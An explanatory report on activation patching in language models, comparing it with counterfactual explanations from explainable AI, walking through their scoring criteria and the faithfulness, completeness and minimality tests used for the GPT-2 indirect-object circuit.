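# Can the quality criteria for counterfactual explanations be used to judge activation patching results?

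## What are activation patching and counterfactual explanations, and how are they alike?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network are responsible for a given behavior. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with one copied from a run on another input, and measures how much the output changes. The technique is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, and it is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks. Counterfactual explanations come from a separate branch of research, explainable AI. They describe what would have had to be different for a model to make another decision, such as how much more a rejected loan applicant would have had to earn to be approved.

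Activation patching and counterfactual explanations both compare what a model did with what it would have done had something been different. Researchers have developed a fairly settled list of criteria for judging counterfactual explanations. Whether it makes sense to apply those criteria to patches depends on how similar the two techniques are.

### A patching experiment, step by step

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in sequence. An activation is the set of numbers that a component of the model produces while processing one input. The vectors at a single token position, one per layer, make up that position's residual stream, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes as the model's running state for that token.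 Inside each layer, attention heads let a position read only from its own residual stream and those of earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. The model uses the final state at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

A competent model will tend to predict "he" after the prompt "The king from Paris said that" and "she" after "The queen from Paris said that". Suppose a researcher wants to know where in the network this difference is located. She uses the king sentence as the base prompt, whose run she will alter, and the queen sentence as the source prompt, which supplies the replacement activation. She also picks a site to patch, such as the residual stream at the second token after layer 6. The experiment takes three runs of the model.

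1. In the source run, the model processes the queen sentence and the researcher saves the activation at the site.
2. In the base run, the model processes the king sentence untouched, and she records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the king sentence again, but when the computation reaches the site she overwrites the activation there with the saved one. Everything after that point runs as usual on the patched state.

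To measure the result she needs a number. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival answer:

$$LD = \text{logit(she)} - \text{logit(he)}$$

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale this so that different prompts become comparable. In the terms used here, their normalised effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{base}}}{LD_{\text{source}} - LD_{\text{base}}}$$

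In an invented example, the base run gives "she" a logit of 11 and "he" a logit of 14, so the logit difference is −3. The source run gives 15 and 12, a difference of +3, and the patched run gives 14 and 12.5, a difference of +1.5. The patch raised the difference by 4.5, and the gap between the base and source runs is 6, so the effect is 4.5/6, or 0.75. An effect of 0 means that the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and an effect of 1 means that it changed the difference to match the source run's. Effects usually fall between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range.

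A single patch reveals little, so researchers usually patch many layers and positions. The architecture determines some of the results in advance. Patching the first token, "The", has no effect, because that position receives no information from the word after it and so has the same activation in both runs. Patching the second token before the first layer is equivalent to changing the word in the prompt, so the effect is exactly 1 (provided "king" and "queen" are one token each, so that the positions line up). Patching the last position after the last layer also gives 1, since the model's answer is computed from that activation. The interesting results lie between these cases, where information about the word moves from the second position to the last.

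*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that, besides the residual stream, experimenters patch whole layers, single attention heads and single neurons, and that one can treat most of these as special cases of patching a subspace. Patching a subspace means replacing the activations along some directions and keeping their base values along the others.

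The result also depends on the direction of copying. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call the prompt on which the model shows the behaviour of interest "clean" and the other prompt "corrupted". Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the original activations were necessary to keep the behaviour. If the behaviour is the answer "she", the experiment above was denoising, and copying the king's activation into the queen sentence would be noising. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can produce very different results and that neither result implies the other.

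Researchers often use patching experiments to find a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that they claim carries out a task. The best-known example is a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Circuits have their own quality criteria: faithfulness (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour), completeness (it contains everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains no unnecessary components).

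### Counterfactual explanations

In the standard example of a counterfactual explanation, a model refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and she is told that she would have got the money with an income of £45,000. The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed such statements as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a particular score because certain variables had particular values, and that it would have returned a specific different score if those variables had taken specific other values and everything else had stayed constant.

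Any one decision has a great many counterfactuals. An income of £4 million would probably have secured the loan as well, and so might a different job combined with a different postcode. Wachter and colleagues therefore asked for a counterfactual that changes as little as possible, and added that a varied set of them will often help more than the single closest one. Later work turned such wishes into criteria. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) lists five, and *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for comparing methods, has measures for all of them except diversity. For the loan they come to this:

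- Validity: the altered application gets the loan.
- Proximity: the altered application lies close to the original one, so £45,000 beats £4 million.
- Sparsity: the alteration touches few entries on the form.
- Plausibility: the altered application resembles ones that real people send in, which excludes a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of employment.
- Diversity: if the applicant receives several counterfactuals, they differ from one another.

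### How far the likeness goes

Wachter and colleagues' definition fits a patch almost word for word. The model ranked "he" above "she" because the residual stream at the second token had the value that "king" gives it after layer 6. If the value had been the one that "queen" gives, with the rest of the state at that layer unchanged, the model would have ranked "she" higher. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical treatment of mechanistic interpretability, defines an interchange intervention in the same way, as fixing some of a model's variables to the values they would have taken under a different input. It also describes causal explanation in general as finding what makes a counterfactual difference.

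In one case the two techniques coincide. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, wanted to explain why an image classifier labelled a bird a crested auklet rather than a red-faced cormorant. They took a second photograph that the classifier did label a cormorant, ran both through the early part of the network, and obtained for each a grid of feature vectors, one per region of the picture. Then they copied cells from the cormorant's grid into the auklet's:

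$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

Here $f(I)$ is the auklet's grid and $f(I')$ the cormorant's, $a$ is a string of zeros and ones that marks which cells to overwrite, $P$ rearranges the cormorant's cells so that any cell can go anywhere, and $\circ$ multiplies cell by cell. The goal is to flip the label with as few ones in $a$ as possible. Checking every combination would take too long, so the method is greedy. It tries every single copy, keeps the one that most raises the probability of "cormorant", and repeats until the label changes. A person then sees the matching regions, such as the beak, marked on both photographs. This is activation patching with the auklet as base and the cormorant as source, and it is also a counterfactual explanation selected for sparsity. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), a follow-up, describes methods that borrow regions from a second image as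 the most popular way to make visual counterfactuals.

Most patches are further from most counterfactual explanations than this, and in several respects.

One difference is that counterfactual explanations change facts outside the model, such as the details of a loan application, while activation patching changes the model's internal activations. Wachter and colleagues saw the focus on external facts as the whole appeal of their proposal. Explaining which of these facts a decision depended on avoids the need to convey a large model's internal state to a layperson, which is extremely hard.

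The alteration is also produced differently. A method for counterfactual explanations searches for a change that flips the decision, and an attempt that doesn't flip it has failed, which is why *CEL* can treat validity as a success rate. In an ordinary patching experiment, the experimenter chooses a source prompt and a site, copies the activation found there, and observes the effect, without searching for a vector. A patch that changes nothing is also a finding, because it suggests that the information was elsewhere or that another component made up for the loss. Validity is therefore a slightly odd criterion for patches, since a researcher who kept only the valid ones would discard much of her evidence. The difference is smaller for methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns by optimisation which directions in activation space to patch, so the familiar worries about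 searching until something works apply there too.

Counterfactual explanations and activation patches also have different audiences. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help the applicant understand the decision, give her grounds for contesting it, and show her what to change next time. She can try to raise her income, but she can't change the state of the bank's model after layer 6. Patches are for researchers, or for people learning how models work, such as the non-experts who use the browser tool of Lincroft and colleagues to drag an activation from one prompt onto another. This matters for the criteria because some of them are appealing because they help the applicant. For example, a short list of changes is easier for her to act on than a long one, but this advantage doesn't apply to patches because nobody has to act on them.

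Activation patching and counterfactual explanations can also be compared by the claims they support. "With £45,000 you would have got the loan" is a claim about one decision by one model, and rerunning the model shows whether it is true. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) complain that the main algorithms lack a theory of causation and so may deliver spurious correlations. This is a serious objection if a reader takes the explanation as a guide to how the world works. It has less force against the narrow claim about the model's output, which needs no theory of causation.

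A patching result, by contrast, usually supports a claim about a mechanism, and such a claim has to hold across many patches. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. They hypothesize that one group of four neurons records whether the first pair is equal and another group of four does the same for the second pair. When the first pair is equal and the second is unequal, the network answers "false". If the hypothesis is right, copying in the second group's values from an input whose second pair is equal should change the answer to "true", and it does. Because Geiger and colleagues set the weights by hand, they could check that the prediction holds for every such swap. A researcher studying a trained model has only a sample of prompts, and as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a patching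 result applies only to the distribution of prompts used to obtain it.

The most important difference is that a patched state may not correspond to any input. Somebody could type in an altered loan application, however strange it is. A patched run mixes two computations that never occur together. In the king and queen experiment, the second position carries the state for "queen", while the states at later positions have already been computed over six layers with "king" in the input.

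Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove something close to this for steering, which is related to patching but adds a vector to the activations instead of swapping them. Prompts are countable, so the internal states they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Under fairly mild assumptions about the model, a steered state matches none of these points with probability one. A steering vector can be chosen so that the state at one token position exactly matches the state from another prompt, but the states at the next position will almost surely differ. They also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered states in three widely used open-weight models and found none.

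The theorems do not mention patching, and a real prompt did produce the patched activation at its own site. But they build on an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues that also applies to patching, which is that distinct prompts almost surely give distinct internal states at every position. If so, only a text that opens with "The queen" produces the patched state at the second position, and only the full king sentence produces the state at the last position, so no single text produces both.

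"No input" here means no text. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that if a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can be fed arbitrary vectors instead of words, then for any given output there is almost always an input that produces it. It is also only a weak objection to a patched state that no prompt produces it exactly, because the state could be very close to a natural one and behave just like it, or it could be far from anything the network has ever processed. The theorems do not distinguish these cases, so experiments are needed to determine how far a patched state departs from natural ones (its divergence) and whether the departure spoils the result.

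### The experimenter's choices

The person running a patching experiment chooses the source prompt, the site and the outcome measure, and each choice can change the result.

The source prompt determines what a patching experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda use the base prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation of the base prompt locates the parts that track the language, and may not affect factual recall. The way the corrupted prompt is made also matters. Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, and compared adding random noise to the vectors of the key words with swapping those words for similar ones. With noise, the effect of patching MLPs showed a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped words the peak hardly stood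 out, and across settings it was between two and five times lower. On the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small, the two methods also picked out different attention heads. All of those heads belonged to the circuit that earlier work had found, but one head that helps with the task appeared to hurt it when noise was used, though not when words were swapped. Zhang and Nanda suspect, on what they call tentative evidence, that noise gives the layers inputs unlike any they normally receive and so breaks the mechanism being studied.

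GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the king sentence has five positions where a patch could make a difference. That gives 720 possible sites for patching one head at one position, not counting pairs of heads, neurons or subspaces. Some of these 720 sites will show an effect by chance.

The outcome measure can mislead even when researchers don't choose it to get the result they want. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, but it can make damage to the model look like partial success. Suppose a patch damages the model so badly that "she" and "he" both end up with a logit of 10. In the worked example above, the difference would go from −3 to 0, giving a normalised effect of 0.5, even though the patch carried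 no information about queens.

Researchers have some ways to guard against this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition whose benchmark fixes the source input for every base input in advance, so competitors cannot pick ones that make their results look better. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two control patches that a result has to outperform. One takes its activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with unrelated tokens, and the other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the proposed circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several outcome measures and looking at the logits of the individual answers.

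These habits are sensible but piecemeal, and a researcher can follow all of them and still use a patch that forces the network into a state it never enters by itself. Researchers working on counterfactual explanations had a similar problem, because far too many altered applications would have flipped the decision. They dealt with it by scoring the alternatives on validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility and diversity. Some of these scores have been tested on patches one at a time, but nobody seems to have applied all five together. It is still unclear whether they can rule out a convenient choice of source prompt, site or measure, and whether they add anything to the faithfulness, completeness and minimality that circuit researchers already ask for.

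## How are counterfactual explanations scored, and do the scores pick out good explanations?

Wachter and colleagues started from a quantity to minimise, and the list of criteria grew out of it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, restate the proposal as a search for the altered case $c$ that makes

$$\text{loss}(f(c), y) + |x - c|$$

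as small as possible. Here $x$ is the original case, $f(c)$ is the model's output for the altered one, and $y$ is the output that the applicant wants. The first part shrinks as the decision approaches the desired one, and the second shrinks as the altered case approaches the original. Validity and proximity are these two parts under other names. Sparsity, plausibility and diversity got formulas of their own in later work, because the basic search kept finding counterfactuals that were correct but of little use to anyone.

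### The five formulas

A single counterfactual either changes the decision or doesn't, so researchers usually report validity for a whole method, as the share of cases in which it succeeds. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, compared ten methods, and five of them found a valid counterfactual for only 39% to 78% of cases, depending on the method and the model. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, a paper on a software package of that name, instead grade each counterfactual by how far its output is from the desired range, with a score of 0 for any output inside it. Mothilal and colleagues warn against pushing the output further than the decision requires. If a model approves loans when its output is above 0.5, a search that aims for 1 will change the application more than it needs to.

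Proximity is a distance, but income in pounds and age in years aren't comparable, so each feature's difference has to be divided by a scale. Wachter and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the cases from the feature's median. For categorical features, such as education, Mothilal and colleagues count any change as a distance of 1, however hard the change would be to make.

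Sparsity is the number of features that differ between the two cases. Brughmans and colleagues trace the preference for short explanations to psychological research which found that people can process only five to nine pieces of information at once. They also point out how rough the count is, since a raise of \$200 and a raise of \$10,000 are both one change. (For a patch that swaps a whole vector, and so changes nearly every number in it, the count needs rethinking altogether.)

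Plausibility is measured in several ways. Dandl and colleagues use the average distance from the counterfactual to its nearest training cases. Another measure uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress the training cases and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a counterfactual badly, the counterfactual is probably unlike the training cases. A third measure, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the data are around the counterfactual with how crowded they are around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher value indicates an outlier. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026), a recent method for tabular data, includes this factor in the quantity its network minimises.

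Diversity is a property of a set of counterfactuals, and its usual formula comes from DiCE, a method by Mothilal and colleagues. It computes a similarity, 1/(1 + distance), for every pair in the set and arranges the similarities in a square matrix $K$. The set's diversity is the determinant of $K$, which is 0 if two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they all move far apart.

### One applicant, two options

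Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and has £5,000 in savings, and that the scales are £10,000 for income and £5,000 for savings. The model refuses her, but it would approve either of these altered applications:

| | Income | Savings | Distance from the original | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | £40,000 | £5,000 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Mixed | £34,000 | £7,000 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 2 |

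Both options are valid, but the mixed option scores better on proximity and the income-only option scores better on sparsity. Dandl and colleagues note that the two criteria tend to agree, since a case with few changes tends to stay close to the original, but this agreement isn't guaranteed.

The options differ from each other by £6,000 of income and £2,000 of savings, a distance of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Their similarity is therefore 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and the diversity of the pair is

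$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - 0.25 = 0.75$$

(DiCE averages the distance over the features where this example adds it up, which would give 0.56.) Now replace the income-only option with an income of £4 million. The diversity rises to almost exactly 1, although the advice has become absurd. Mothilal and colleagues saw this coming, and so DiCE minimises a sum in which diversity has to compete with the other terms:

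$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{loss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K)$$

Here $k$ is the number of counterfactuals in the set. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much closeness and variety count, and somebody has to choose them.

Plausibility can favour either option, depending on which approved applicants are in the bank's records. If the most similar approved applicant earned £41,000 and had £5,500 saved, the income-only option is 0.2 away from her and the mixed option is 1.0 away, so the income-only option scores better. If the records also contained an approved applicant who earned £35,000 and had £7,000 saved, the mixed option would be only 0.1 away from a real case and would score better.

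### When the scores disagree

These conflicts are common in real data. Brughmans and colleagues' method first finds the training case most similar to the original among those the model correctly puts in the other class. It then copies feature values from that case into the original, one at a time, keeping the best copy at each step, until the decision changes. (Goyal and colleagues' greedy copying between bird photographs works in much the same way.) Three versions of the method define the best copy differently. One uses the largest change in the model's score per changed feature, another uses the largest change per unit of distance, and a third also takes the autoencoder's error into account. A fourth version skips the copying and returns the training case itself.

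The comparison covered 40 datasets, two kinds of model and 200 explained cases for each combination. The table gives the four versions' average ranks among the ten methods when the model was a neural network (1 is best). The last column gives the share of counterfactuals that also changed the decision of a second model, a random forest trained on the same data.

| What the version optimises | Sparsity | Proximity | Plausibility | Works on the second model |
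|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 68.3% |
| Proximity | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 68.7% |
| Plausibility | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 81.3% |
| Nothing (returns a real case) | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 94.3% |

Plausibility trades off against sparsity and proximity. In an example from Brughmans and colleagues, a model predicts that a 52-year-old saleswoman who works 60 hours a week earns less than \$50,000 a year. In both the sparsity and proximity versions of the explanation, a capital gain of \$5,178 would have changed the prediction. The plausibility version also adds two years to her age, presumably because people with capital gains tend to be older, and the person in the real case from the training data also works ten hours a week less. All four explanations include the capital gain, and the shortest isolates it best.

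The last column of the table is the best argument for plausibility here, since it measures whether counterfactuals also work on another model rather than how closely they resemble the data. A bank may replace its model between an applicant's first and second visits, and she would want the advice to still work. However, more plausible counterfactuals don't always transfer better. When the random forest was the model being explained, 76% of DiCE's counterfactuals also worked on the neural network, against 69.6% of the plausibility version's, although DiCE ranked worse on all four measures of plausibility. Transfer also matters mainly for advice, and someone who patches a network wants to know how that particular network works and may not care whether another would react the same way.

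Brughmans and colleagues also tested how much the rankings of methods depend on the formula used. Four ways of computing distance gave almost the same ranking, with correlations above 0.9. Four ways of measuring plausibility agreed much less, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.75. A report of plausibility scores is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure. A researcher who tries several measures and publishes the most flattering one has as much freedom to shape the result as one who tries several source prompts.

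Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, ran nine methods on four datasets and found that none was superior to the others. On a German credit dataset, the method whose counterfactuals were closest to the originals (an average distance of 0.62) put them 4.18 from their nearest training cases. For another method, which selects from existing cases, the corresponding distances were 5.05 and 1.91. This comparison makes the first method look better than it is, because it found a usable counterfactual for only 13% of applicants, while the second almost never failed. Proximity also conflicted with what they call discriminative power, the share of a counterfactual's neighbours that the model assigns to the same class as the counterfactual. Proximity favours counterfactuals near the boundary where the model's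 decision changes, while discriminative power favours those farther from it.

Stępka and colleagues propose a way to choose among counterfactuals. For one person in a census dataset, nine methods produced 82 counterfactuals. They discarded 5 that did not change the prediction and 18 that altered the person's race, sex or native country. Of the remaining 59, they removed 46 that were dominated, meaning that some other counterfactual did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. They then defined an ideal counterfactual with the best value found for each criterion, and chose whichever of the last 13 was closest to it.

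Treating the criteria as equally important in the last step is a choice. Removing the dominated candidates doesn't require that choice, because nobody who accepts the criteria could prefer a dominated candidate. This removal step could be applied to patches without deciding how to trade sparsity against plausibility, though it would tend to leave more than one patch.

### A counterfactual can be close to real cases and still rest on nothing

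Laugel et al. (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, argue that even nearness to the training data is not enough. They first define a score, which they call proximity, for what this report calls plausibility. It is the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified case of its new class, divided by the distance from that case to its own nearest neighbour in the class. A score around 1 means the counterfactual fits in with the other cases in that class. On a simplified version of a standard dataset of iris flowers, two methods gave the same flower counterfactuals with scores of 0.82 and 12.98.

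Their second criterion is connectedness. A counterfactual is connected to a real case if a chain of points links them, each less than a small distance $\varepsilon$ from the next, and the model gives every point in the chain the same classification. In the loan example, a series of small changes must lead from the proposed application to that of a real approved customer, and the model must approve every application along the way.

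This question matters because a trained model produces an output for every input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. Training may accidentally create a small region where the model outputs "approve" even though no approved applicant was ever in it. A counterfactual in that region is valid. It may also be close to the original, and even to a real approved case on the other side of a thin strip of refusals. Yet the approval doesn't reflect anything the model learned from approved applicants.

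In a demonstration by Laugel and colleagues, 17.8% of the counterfactuals were not connected to any training case of their class. This shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does, because they used two-dimensional data and deliberately chose a setting that made the classifier form pockets with no training cases. Connections are also much harder to check in a space with thousands of dimensions. But of all the criteria for counterfactuals, connectedness comes closest to what a researcher wants to know about a patch, which is whether the network gave the new answer for the reasons that normally produce it.

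### Adversarial examples, and searching a learned space instead

When applied to images, the original formula can produce adversarial examples, which are images that look unchanged to a person but get a different label from the classifier. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of roughly 200,000 numbers. A search that is free to adjust all of them can change many by tiny amounts, each in the direction that favours the new label, until the classifier changes its answer. The resulting image scores perfectly on validity and very well on proximity, but it is a poor explanation because a person can't see what changed.

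Sparsity doesn't solve this. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that penalizing the number of changed pixels would rule out simple and meaningful changes that affect the whole picture, such as different lighting.

Their solution is to stop editing pixels. They first train a generative model, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a short vector $z$ and a generator $G$ that turns such vectors back into images. The vectors make up the latent space. To find a counterfactual, they encode the image and then repeatedly change the vector a little in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the new label:

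$$z \leftarrow z + \eta \nabla_z f(G(z))$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's score and $\eta$ is the step size. The search ends when the score reaches its target, and $G(z)$ is then the counterfactual. The generator has learned to produce images like those in its training data, so it can't easily add the faint, meaningless patterns of an adversarial example. One test on handwritten digits searched a latent space of 64 numbers instead of 784 pixels, starting from a 6 that the classifier had misclassified as a 0. As the search proceeded, the stroke at the top left of the digit grew longer and the classifier's score for 6 rose. In other cases, a 4 turned into a 9 as its left prong curled over.

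These results are easy to interpret, but they are illustrations. Goldwasser and Hooker did not compare their method with many others, because they were aiming for ease of use more than the best possible images. The method also starts from the generator's reconstruction of the image, which only approximates the original, so some of the difference between the two pictures may have nothing to do with the classifier. The generator also limits how natural the images look.

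Tabular methods have also moved to latent spaces, but for a different reason. Markou and colleagues compute the local outlier factor in the latent space of an autoencoder because density-based methods work better with fewer dimensions. The factor may therefore work poorly if applied directly to activations with thousands of dimensions.

A search in latent space resembles activation patching in that it changes an internal vector and lets a network compute the rest, but the vector belongs to the generative model, not the classifier. The classifier processes the finished image from the beginning, so its internal states are always ones that a possible input produces, which activation patching does not guarantee.

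An adversarial example can give true information about a classifier, such as "with these pixels, the classifier would have output 6", and someone debugging the classifier might badly want to know it. It fails as an explanation for a person who needs a difference she can see and describe. Researchers who patch networks are closer to the person debugging, so they can't just adopt the verdict that such cases are bad. They need a reason of their own, such as evidence that the network produced its output by a route it doesn't normally use.

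### What people do when they make counterfactuals themselves

Most claims that one kind of counterfactual is better for people rest on intuition. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) cite a survey in which only about 7% of papers on counterfactual methods had compared rival algorithms in a user study. They had people make counterfactuals, then scored these in the same way as counterfactuals produced by algorithms.

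Delaney and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and picked 50 that it had misclassified. Forty-two computer science students saw each digit with the wrong label and the right one, and edited it with a digital pen and eraser "to help the program correctly label the image". Half of the students were told to make the smallest possible changes. A pilot with five more students used 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas. Delaney and colleagues then ran four algorithms on the same images. One was Wachter and colleagues' original method, two added a term for plausibility, and the fourth, Revise, searched a latent space.

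People made much larger changes than Wachter and colleagues' method and the two methods with a plausibility term. This was true even of the students told to change as little as possible, though they changed less than the others. Revise's changes to the digits were about as large as people's, or larger, depending on the distance measure. The changes to the doodles also clearly differed in kind. To turn a supposed mushroom into a helicopter, people drew rotor blades, while Revise found no counterfactual and the other algorithms imperceptibly altered a few pixels.

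The results for plausibility depend on the measure, as we would expect from Brughmans and colleagues' correlations. When Delaney and colleagues ran the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off, it gave the right label to people's digits with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms' digits. People's digits were also the most similar to typical examples of the right digit. But they scored only 0.06 on a version of the local outlier factor where higher is better. Revise's images scored highest on that measure, at 0.32, but had the lowest average probability, 0.33.

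Delaney and colleagues conclude that people don't explain by minimal edits, and that methods built on proximity therefore have the wrong goal. Their result counts against the assumption that people would give the closest counterfactual, but it gives weaker support to the conclusion about methods. The students were trying to help a program read a digit, so they had reason to draw a clear one. They also had no apparent way to find the classifier's boundary, so they could hardly have stopped just past it. For each digit, Delaney and colleagues averaged the 42 edited versions into one image before scoring it, and an average of many drawings may look more typical than any of them. Most importantly, the study shows which explanations people produce, and these may not be the ones that help them understand a model.

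Studies with human participants have had mixed results, judging by Delaney and colleagues' review. Förster and colleagues found that people rated counterfactuals from a newer method as more realistic and more suitable than those from Wachter and colleagues' method. Kuhl and colleagues compared methods that take the density of the data into account with methods that don't, and found no evidence that people could tell them apart. Van der Waa and colleagues found in a carefully controlled study that counterfactual explanations of advice on insulin did not improve people's knowledge, and that people followed the advice even when it was wrong.

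Goyal and colleagues' bird experiment is the most relevant to patching, because their method copies activations from the model's run on one photograph into its run on another. Of the 26 people tested, those who saw the regions the method selected were right 77.8% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those who saw regions highlighted without a counterfactual and 71.1% for those who had no explanation. This order is encouraging, but the differences were far from statistically significant, and Delaney and colleagues calculate that a design like this needs more than 100 participants.

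## How are circuits scored for faithfulness, completeness and minimality?

Circuit researchers judge an explanation by how well it matches the network, and mostly leave aside whether it helps anyone understand. They ask whether a circuit can perform its task without the rest of the network (faithfulness), whether components outside it do the same job (completeness), and whether any components inside it are unnecessary (minimality). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) turned these questions into criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild* and tried them on GPT-2 small's circuit for the "John and Mary" sentences.

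### The circuit for indirect objects

The correct completion of "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" is the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John", which appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates. Across 100,000 of them, the model's logit for the indirect object was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the subject, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

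They then worked backwards from the output, patching the paths out of one attention head at a time, and identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each head is included only at certain token positions, so the circuit covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Some heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Others then carry that information to the last position, where it steers a group of heads called name movers away from "John". The name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Two more heads lower the logit of the correct name, which Wang and colleagues speculate may help the model hedge against high-loss mistakes.

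When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads that normally don't do this copying had taken it over. Someone looking only at the output would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. A circuit that left out the eight backup heads would also still have worked. These two problems are why Wang and colleagues wanted more than one criterion.

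### The three formulas

Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ the average when only the circuit $C$ runs normally. Faithfulness requires the gap between them to be small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap for the 26 heads was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score of 3.56. But Wang and colleagues removed only attention heads and left every MLP running, so the 87% is the performance of the 26 heads together with all the MLPs.

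The percentage is easier to compare across models than the gap. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on these sentences and searched for the circuit again at several stages. The gap grew from 0.10 after one pass through the data to 0.25 after ten, but the full model's logit difference also grew, from 6.32 to 15.51, and the circuits found at those two stages both recovered 98.4% of it.

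Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when the same components are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$. To see why this adds something, suppose that a model contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and that either of them is enough for a logit difference of 3. A researcher who finds only $C_1$ has a perfectly faithful circuit, since $F(C_1)$ and $F(M)$ are both 3. Now let $K$ be the whole of $C_1$. Nothing remains of the researcher's circuit, so its logit difference drops to 0, while the model still reaches 3 through $C_2$. The incompleteness score is 3, and it reveals that she missed something.

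A circuit of realistic size has too many subsets $K$ to check them all. A set of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, and each would require running many prompts through both the circuit and the model. Wang and colleagues instead drew some subsets at random, used each group of heads (such as the name movers) as a subset, and ran a greedy search that built up $K$ one component at a time to maximise the score. The random subsets and the groups gave small scores. The greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. These subsets usually mixed heads from several groups in no recognisable pattern. If the search had found no high-scoring subset, that would have been weaker evidence that the circuit was complete, because the search could have missed one among the millions it never tried.

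Minimality requires that every component $v$ of the circuit matters in at least some situation. For each $v$ there should be a subset $K$ of the other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Without $K$, the test would reject components that have a backup. In the example of the two circuits, the complete answer is $C_1$ and $C_2$ together, yet removing one component of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is intact. If the researcher first removes $C_2$, removing that component as well takes the logit difference from 3 to 0.

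All 26 heads passed, but the test was lenient. The smallest effect was about 1% of the model's logit difference, and a head needs only one $K$ to pass, which the researcher is free to search for. For most heads, Wang and colleagues used the rest of the head's group as $K$, but they chose $K$ more carefully for some.

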